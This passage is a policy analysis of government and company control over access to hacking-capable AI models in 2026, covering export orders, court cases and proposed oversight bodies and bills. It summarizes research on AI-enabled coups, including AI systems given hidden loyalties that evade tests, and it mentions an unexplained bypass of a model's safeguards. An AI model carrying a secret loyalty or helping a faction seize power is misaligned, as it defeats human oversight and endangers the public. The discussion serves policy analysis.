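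If a developer releases a model with new hacking abilities to everyone at once, attackers and defenders get it on the same day. Giving it to defenders first lets them find and fix flaws before attackers have it, and a flaw that everyone has fixed is useless to an attacker, however good the attacker's model later becomes.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software by May 22. Firefox's makers, who had early access, fixed 271 bugs in one release.

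Fixing flaws has been much slower elsewhere. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, and only 97 of those flaws, about 6 percent, had a fix. Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, gives these figures in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* and argues that there are too few people to check and repair the code. Some of the reports were probably recent, so the low share partly reflects normal delays. But a head start helps a project with nobody to write the fixes much less than it helps a company with a large security team.

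In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published in September, OpenAI commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical help for under-resourced defenders of essential services.

A head start also works best if there is a limited number of flaws to find, which may not be the case. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of these, 588 were previously unknown, although experts had been inspecting the code for years. In July, a similar study with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced exploits for less than a fifth as many flaws in total.

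If every new model finds flaws that the previous one missed, defenders will need a head start with each generation. AI companies would then have to keep choosing who gets it, so a precaution meant to be temporary would give them lasting power.

### The security experts' open letter

The June order took tools away from the defenders whom gating was supposed to help. In an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, more than 80 security leaders asked the government to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized the letter, and Hendrix (2026) interviewed him about the group's reasons in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*.

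The signatories argued that models like Mythos were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good. Stamos thought Mythos was probably the best available, mainly because it could search a huge program for hours and then write a complete attack. He said the Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to do only simpler tasks, which many other public models could also do.

Stamos also said that defenders could no longer rely on fixing flaws one at a time, because AI had made them so easy to find. They needed AI to detect and stop attacks quickly, and Fable 5 had looked promising for this.

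These arguments are in some tension. If other models were nearly as good as Fable 5, defenders could have used those while it was unavailable, but if Fable 5 was much better, a bypass of its safeguards would have been more valuable to attackers. Both arguments can still be right if Fable 5 was better at running a company's defenses but no better at the tasks in Amazon's report. Stamos works for a company that sells AI security products, so he had a professional interest in the outcome.

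The immediate damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Stamos warned that suddenly losing an established model such as Claude Opus 4.8 would have caused serious failures around the world. Most companies have no tested substitute that takes over automatically.

Krikorian supported the letter and argued more broadly that openness has consistently favored defenders because they are more numerous and better coordinated. The patching figures he cites make that doubtful for software that few people maintain. An attacker needs only one working flaw, while defenders have to get a fix written and installed on every affected computer.

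### Power over customers and competitors

AI companies can withdraw trusted access as well as grant it. Anthropic may do so at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's published terms are broader and let it suspend a customer without a refund if it considers this necessary to protect its services or business. An applicant rejected by Anthropic can reapply after seven days, but the company's rules do not mention an appeal to anyone outside the company.

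The programs also affect competition among security firms. Under its partner program, OpenAI gives its models to large firms such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which use them for their customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says the customers do not get direct access to the models. This arrangement spreads the benefits without giving attack tools to thousands of companies, but it helps firms that are already large. A smaller competitor without access has to persuade customers that it can do the same work with a weaker tool.

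Anthropic lets approved firms do security work for clients, but each service needs separate approval. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers give the model their own instructions. Anthropic also sells its own security product, Claude Security, which scans code and suggests repairs. The company has a commercial interest in decisions about firms that could become its rivals, although its published reasons for refusing access do not include competition.

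These conflicts of interest will matter more as the market grows. Shao reports that the research firm Gartner expected worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity to reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the 2025 figure. Shao also reports that OpenAI sees security as an important way to win more business customers. Reddie warns that the government is turning AI firms into "de facto gatekeepers" whose commercial incentives may not match the public interest.

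Competition among AI companies limits their power to decide who gets access. A firm that Anthropic turns down can apply to OpenAI or Google. But this helps little if all three use similar criteria or if one company's model is far ahead of the others.

### Could exclusive access help someone seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a much more extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup normally needs many helpers, including soldiers who will follow illegal orders and officials who will keep the government running. Their refusal is one of the main protections against a coup. The paper describes three ways in which advanced AI could weaken it:

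- Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them.
- People who build AI could give it a secret loyalty to themselves that tests fail to detect.
- A few people could get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking, weapons development, persuasion and strategy.

Exclusive access is the danger most relevant to gating. But Glasswing made access less exclusive than if Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview for itself. By June, the company had chosen about 200 organizations to receive access, including Google, one of its main competitors. Davidson and his coauthors recommend this kind of sharing, in which several independent parties get access to the most capable systems. They also recommend rules against misuse and audits for secret loyalties.

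By their reasoning, the most dangerous time is before a developer has shared a model with anyone, when the developer's leaders can already use it and outsiders may not know what it can do. Delaying a release protects the public from criminals but prolongs that period. Early access for government agencies, which Anthropic promised when the June order ended, lets someone outside the company check the model, but for a time only the company and the state have it.

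A hacking model alone would not be enough to carry out the coups the paper describes, because someone would still have to control the streets and run the government. The argument is strongest for AI that can also do the work of soldiers and officials. It is therefore a weak objection to today's security programs, but a good reason not to let a similar arrangement become permanent for every future ability.

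### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also use their power over AI companies, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The Pentagon later wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

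The talks broke down in February 2026. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on a Friday. When Anthropic did not give in, he announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology.

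In March the Pentagon formally labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The company had to challenge the labels in two courts, which have disagreed.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Blocked one label and the wider bans while the case continued |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend the other label |
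| August | Federal district court in San Francisco | Found the first label unlawful |
| September 25 | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Upheld the second label by two votes to one |

In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found the Pentagon's action "likely both contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious," according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. The August ruling went further, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

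The Washington court considered a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform national security tasks. The decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering further review. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, criticizes the ruling for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

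Katsas's argument has some force, because a company that supplies a model to the military has power over it. If officers come to depend on Claude, Anthropic could limit their operations by changing what the model will do. An elected government has a better claim than a private company to decide which lawful operations to carry out.

But the Pentagon could have solved that problem by ending the contract and buying another model. Hegseth's original ban on all business with Anthropic went much further. It would have forced contractors to choose between the company and the military, even for unrelated work. Such a threat can do damage before a court rules on it. The Washington court refused to suspend the label in April, but it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain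 Risk* (2026).

### Was the June order retaliation?

Because of this history, some critics suspected that the June export order was another punishment. Stamos said officials might have overreacted to a security report they did not fully understand or, less charitably, might have wanted an excuse to punish a company that had not "bent the knee."

The administration replied that it had acted on a real weakness that Anthropic would not fix. Anthropic's side disputed this. Krikorian points out that the public cannot tell which account is true, because the government published no technical findings and no standard that the model had failed.

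The critics' best evidence is the lack of a standard. Stamos compared the order to grounding an airliner, where the manufacturer knows which rule it broke and what it must fix. Anthropic had no such rule to follow, and other companies kept selling models with the same capabilities.

Other facts fit a security motive better. The warning came from Amazon, an Anthropic investor with no obvious reason to help officials punish the company. The government also asked OpenAI two weeks later to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and it lifted the order on Anthropic after the company built a better filter. The August ruling makes the charge of retaliation more believable, but it concerned the Pentagon's actions in February and March, not the Commerce Department's in June. Officials could also have had both motives, acting on a genuine security concern but more harshly because they distrusted the company.

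Krikorian's main objection applies whatever the motive. He notes that under the administration's own national security memo, no company should be able to disable, without government approval, an AI system that the military depends on. In June, officials did much the same to civilian users in a single evening, and no independent body reviewed the decision.

### American power over allies

Foreign users of American AI have even less influence over such decisions. When Lutnick partly lifted the order on June 26, more than 100 "trusted" American organizations regained access to Mythos 5, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). For the next four days, an Indian engineer at an approved American company could use the model, but a British hospital could not. The encryption rules of the 1990s also favored American companies' foreign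 subsidiaries over other foreign customers.

The US government still helps decide who gets the strongest tools. Anthropic reviews applications for its top tier with the government, so American officials have a say in whether a Japanese team may use Claude to test attacks on Japan's power grid. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organizations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

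Allies have also benefited from the programs. SiliconANGLE cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency received access to Mythos Preview in June. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that a small number of unnamed Indian organizations also received access. But a decision made in Washington or San Francisco could end these organizations' access, and their own governments could do little about it.

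Hendrix reported that the June order had alarmed foreign governments and made them question whether to rely on American AI. That concern gives countries more reason to build their own AI, just as dependence on the American GPS signal helped persuade Europe to build Galileo. But few countries can afford to train a frontier model. Stamos cited a cheaper precaution from Niels Provos, a former Google security engineer, who suggested keeping an open-weight model as a backup.

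The best open-weight models are Chinese, so an ally that takes this advice may replace one dependence with another. The new dependence would be weaker in one respect, because China could stop publishing new models but could not take back weights the ally had already downloaded.

### Would publishing the weights disperse power?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a government order can't cut off everyone's access. But the people with the most computing power can still do far more with those weights than others can.

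The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 was too large for home computers, but Stamos noted that several companies offered to run it cheaply, including in American data centers. Most users would therefore depend on a cloud company for access instead of the model's developer. That is an improvement as long as many companies offer the model, because a customer turned away by one can use another. If only a few companies owned enough chips, they could restrict access again, or a government could order them to.

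Suppose running one copy of a large model takes 16 AI chips. At $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, roughly what they cost in a large cluster, the hardware for one copy costs $480,000 to $800,000. A company with 100,000 chips could run 6,250 copies at once and search 6,250 times as much code in the same time as a company running one copy of the same model. This matters in security work, where a thorough search is expensive. Stamos said Palo Alto Networks had spent about $1 million to have Mythos examine the company's own software.

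Small groups would still gain a lot from published weights. A hospital could keep its defenses running during a political dispute, and a criminal gang could attack that hospital without a developer monitoring how it used the model. Neither would need to run thousands of copies. The coups that Davidson and his coauthors fear would require AI on a far larger scale, to replace soldiers, officials and other workers. Publishing weights would therefore do least to limit the organizations with the most chips, and it would give small-scale attackers abilities that restricted access is meant to keep from them.

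## Which safeguards could make access restrictions narrower and more accountable?

Governments have already tried most of the safeguards that critics of the June 2026 order want. Exemptions for security research fixed a badly written 2013 control on hacking tools, but only after years of negotiation. Deadlines helped exporters most when they could go ahead if officials didn't respond in time. People who sued over export rules rarely got a ruling soon enough for it to help them.

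### How a control on spyware caught security researchers

In the early 2010s, European companies sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. FinFisher, a product of the British-German Gamma Group, turned up in e-mails sent to Bahraini activists, and the Italian company Hacking Team sold a similar program. In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added such products to their common control list.

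The drafters defined "intrusion software" as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that also either takes or changes data or makes a program carry out someone else's instructions. They controlled the products that create, deliver or operate this software and the technology needed to develop it. They did not control the software itself, so a traveler with an infected laptop did not break the law.

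Security researchers objected that this described their own work. An exploit written to test a flaw also defeats a computer's protections and makes it run new instructions, so an explanation of how the exploit works could count as controlled technology. A researcher in Texas might therefore have needed a license to warn a software maker in Germany about a flaw in its product.

In May 2015, BIS proposed an American version that required a license for every destination except Canada. It received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licenses, because its security staff worked in many countries and discussed flaws with one another. That autumn, HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because Japan's version of the rule was too complicated.

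BIS shelved its proposal, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to rewrite the control. In December 2017, the members exempted technology exchanged to report a flaw to someone who can fix it or to respond to an attack. BIS added a broader exception that took effect in March 2022. It lets companies send most controlled tools to most countries without a license, but it keeps restrictions on many foreign governments. It also does not apply if the exporter knows the customer plans to break into systems without permission.

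The control therefore took more than eight years to reach a workable form in the United States. It did less to curb the spyware trade, because each government still decided whether to deny licenses to its own companies. Italy, for example, gave Hacking Team a general license and withdrew it only in 2016, the year after leaked e-mails exposed customers such as Sudan.

The Wassenaar exemptions cover activities, so any researcher who reports a flaw can rely on them. The partial exemption that Lutnick granted on June 26, 2026, covered a list of named organizations. A list is easier to enforce, but it gives more power to whoever writes it and leaves out capable defenders unknown to officials. With AI, an attacker can abuse an exemption for activities by claiming to be testing his own network. Developers would still have to check users, but they could use public criteria that anyone may try to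 meet.

### Published criteria and foreign availability

BIS published its 2015 proposal and asked for comments, so researchers could point out its mistakes before it bound anyone. The June order gave outsiders no such chance because, as Rozenshtein explains, an "is informed" letter needs no public notice and comment. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that acting without published criteria discredits export controls. It predicts that companies will respond to arbitrary rules by gaming them or complying selectively.

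Five Democratic senators made a similar complaint in August, asking what standards officials use to decide that a model threatens national security and which laws let them restrict it (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators accepted that the administration might have been responding to real dangers.

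Officials can publish the ability that worries them and the level at which they will act, while keeping the test questions secret, because publishing every detail of a test would help a developer train its model to pass.

The June order would have had trouble passing a foreign availability test, because Anthropic found that a Chinese model could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. R Street says the same bypass also worked on an American competitor's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

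The test could also support restrictions. In the July evaluations of Kimi K3, the best closed models were far better than K3 at attacking Chrome, and officials could have cited that result to defend a restriction on writing browser exploits. The test works only if officials name a specific ability, and they would have to repeat it often because the next open-weight release might change the result.

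### Expiry dates and deadlines

An order with no end date can remain in force after it has stopped serving its purpose because nobody has to defend it. Secrecy orders on inventions from the 1930s were still in force in 1980, and the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for eighteen months after officials stopped enforcing it.

Whether a permission or a restriction expires matters as much as when it expires. The 1996 deal on 56-bit encryption gave companies six-month permissions, which increased the government's influence because companies had to keep satisfying officials. A temporary restriction has the opposite effect, because officials lose their power unless they can justify renewing it.

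The effect of a time limit also depends on what happens when officials miss it. In the 1990s, the State Department could hold up a sale indefinitely by not answering. Under a January 2000 rule, officials could still stop a sale to a private customer, but the seller could go ahead if they did not respond within 30 days.

### Who checks the evidence?

The National Research Council's 1996 panel is a useful precedent for independent technical review, because members with security clearances could examine the government's classified case and then publicly disagree with it. But the panel took 18 months and could only advise.

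The June order involved no such check. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took his researchers' findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the shutdown followed within about a day. Rasser, a vice president at the technology policy group Special Competitive Studies Project, complains that no independent body validated the findings and that officials left no public written record.

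CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, is the obvious body to do this work. It has conducted more than 40 evaluations, but Rasser reports that it has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement for CAISI to review models will be effective only if the agency can keep up with every frontier release.

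The institute also asks whether government staff or private assessors should do the testing. It thinks government testers could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. They would be more independent of the companies but not of the administration, because the commerce secretary, who signed the June letter, can dismiss CAISI's leaders at will.

### Appeal to a court

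Neither Daniel Bernstein nor Legion LegalTech got a final ruling before the government backed down. Courts can act faster when the law gives them clear grounds. When the Pentagon imposed two supply chain labels on Anthropic, a judge blocked one of them the same month.

Courts have less power to review export controls because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the Commerce Department's export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion therefore argued that Lutnick had no power to issue the order. It relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorize decisions of great economic or political importance. According to Rasser, that doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against President Trump's emergency tariffs.

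Arguing that Congress did not clearly grant a power can defeat an order, but it does not test the evidence for the order. If Congress had clearly given Lutnick the power, Legion could have lost even if the security problem was trivial. A useful right of appeal would let a judge decide whether the evidence supports the restriction, and quickly suspend the restriction if it does not.

### The voluntary review of June 2026

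In May 2026, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said officials were considering a security review for AI models similar to the approval process for new drugs, but the administration chose a much weaker one. According to R Street, the president dropped a planned 90-day review period after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies relative to China. Executive Order 14409 cut the period to 30 days, made the review voluntary, and ruled out mandatory licensing. It also directs agencies to develop classified tests.

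The company decides whether to take part and whether to release its model. Officials make no formal decision, so the company has nothing to appeal. Taking part also gave Fable 5's developer little protection, since the Commerce Department restricted the model after the government had reportedly approved its release.

The arrangement has since become less voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*. Hashim and colleagues describe the administration's current approach as licensing in practice. If they are right, companies face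 a license requirement without the written standards and right of appeal that a law could provide.

### Amodei's power to block

A few days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a federal power to "block or deter deployment" of models that pose unacceptable risks. Under his proposal, which Rozenshtein quotes, the government would decide in light of a third party's assessment. Amodei also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The June order did not meet those conditions, because it relied on contested facts and applied no published standard.

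Anthropic's later lobbying raised doubts about how much power it wanted the government to have. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it arguably made a dangerous release harder to stop legally than it already was. A company that the government has just shut down has good reason to want limits on official power, but it also has a commercial interest in making those limits too strict.

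### Rasser's graduated remedies

Rasser wants Congress to turn CAISI into an independent agency with the power to act on its findings. The agency would normally have 30 days to review a model before release, with outside experts checking its work. If it learned of an urgent threat, it would have 72 hours to examine the claim before issuing a temporary order, and would then have to give a full written decision within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof, orders would lapse if officials missed a deadline, and companies could go to court.

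The remedy would depend on the problem:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the safeguards | A fix and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Release with conditions, narrower access and more record-keeping |
| A highly dangerous ability behind weak safeguards | Temporary restrictions until the company improves the safeguards |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

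If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, Fable 5 needed only a fix and monitoring, which is close to what the company eventually provided. If the administration's account is right, the model belonged in one of the last two rows of the table. The proposal therefore depends on whether the agency could find out within 72 hours which account was right.

Rasser's deadlines also might not make restrictions shorter. A temporary order could stay in force for up to 30 days while the agency prepared its decision, whereas the June restrictions lasted 18 days. His system would improve on the June restrictions mainly by making most orders narrower.

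Critics expect any such agency to end up serving the industry it regulates. Rasser replies that this already happens when outcomes depend on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number." He would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, fund it from taxes instead of industry fees, and make Congress renew it periodically. These precautions are sensible, but he goes too far in saying that the agency's risk of capture must be lower than today's. An agency could favor established companies for years by setting requirements that newcomers cannot afford to meet, while a phone call can affect one decision.

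A properly equipped CAISI would cost taxpayers little. Rasser cites an estimate of about $84 million a year, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter. He also wants allied governments to recognize each other's reviews. Foreign customers would then get more warning of American decisions, but they would still have no say in them.

### Chatham House's layers

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), published by the London think tank Chatham House before the June order, argues that any single control will eventually fail. It suggests combining three, so that an adversary would have to get around all of them at once: thresholds on the computing power used for training, limits on what people may ask a model and how often, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud.

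Limits on the number of questions could hinder distillation without affecting ordinary customers. But enforcing limits on content would require officials or companies to monitor what people ask. Chatham House does not propose a procedure for deciding individual cases or appealing mistakes. It notes that the system depends on the United States and China, whose companies own most of the infrastructure, so other countries would still rely on decisions made in Washington or Beijing.

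### Three bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, with several cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original bill set heavier duties for larger developers and required independent audits. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, which sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organizations to examine the models.

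Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the bill, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers," according to Capitol Releases. Competition could encourage better tests, but it could also reward the most lenient verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies competed for banks' business and gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later failed. Freedman proposes holding verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. That will be difficult for catastrophes, because even a careless verifier may go years without one.

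Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the regulator's approval before a company could release an advanced model. It too relies on independent verifiers. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would have government evaluators test a company's models before the company used them internally as well as before it released them. Of the safeguards discussed here, only this one directly targets the period when a developer's leaders have a powerful model that outsiders have not seen. The draft would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the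 law would include due process and a targeted emergency power for serious and immediate dangers.

The timing of that emergency power is a weakness. Hashim and colleagues report that the commerce secretary would get it almost immediately, while most other measures would start 18 months later. The secretary could therefore halt a model before most of the system for testing it was in place, which would be uncomfortably similar to what happened in June.

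| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | Appeal or other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | The company | Classified government tests | None, since officials make no formal decision |
| Amodei | The government | A third-party assessment | Protection against favoritism |
| Rasser | A new independent agency | Its own review, checked by outsiders | Courts |
| Chatham House | Governments, together with allies | Computing power, questions asked and customers' identities | None proposed |
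| FRONTIER Act | A new Commerce regulator | Independent verifiers' findings | Courts, unless Congress excludes them |
| MONITOR Act | A new Commerce regulator, which must approve each release | Independent verifiers' findings | Courts, unless Congress excludes them |
| SAFE AI Act | The commerce secretary | Tests by government evaluators inside the company | Due process, and courts unless Congress excludes them |

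The entries for the bills reflect the ordinary rule that companies can challenge a federal regulator under the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress excluded export controls from that rule, so it could do the same for these bills.

### Can these procedures handle a fast or secret threat?

In June, officials believed that anyone with an account might be able to turn Fable 5 into a hacking tool. If they were right, attackers could have used it throughout a month of hearings, and publishing the evidence would have shown more attackers how to do it. Skeptics also doubt that anyone can properly evaluate a frontier model in 72 hours when its developers spend months on the task.

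Rasser answers that an emergency review would check one specific claim against results the agency already had from testing the model before release. That is plausible for the five large developers that have agreements with CAISI. It would not work for a company that had never submitted its model, or for an ability that nobody had thought to test.

Even 72 hours may be too long if attackers are already using the flaw. A law could allow officials to act at once and require them to justify the order afterwards, as American surveillance law already does. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must apply to a special court within seven days. The judges have access to classified evidence and meet in secret. The suspect cannot answer the government's case, because telling him about the wiretap would defeat its purpose. An AI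 company would know about an order to shut down its model, so its lawyers could answer the government's case if they had security clearances.

Officials can also keep technical details from the public while sharing them with the developer. Anthropic said Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger, although the company needed those details to fix it. Officials could have given Anthropic the full technical evidence and told everyone else which ability concerned them, what they had ordered and when the order would end.

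The government can reasonably restrict access to a hosted model first and explain later, because the company can restore access if officials turn out to be wrong. An emergency order cannot recall copies of an open-weight model once the weights are published. The government would have to review the weights before publication, when it has time to give reasons and a court has time to hear an appeal.
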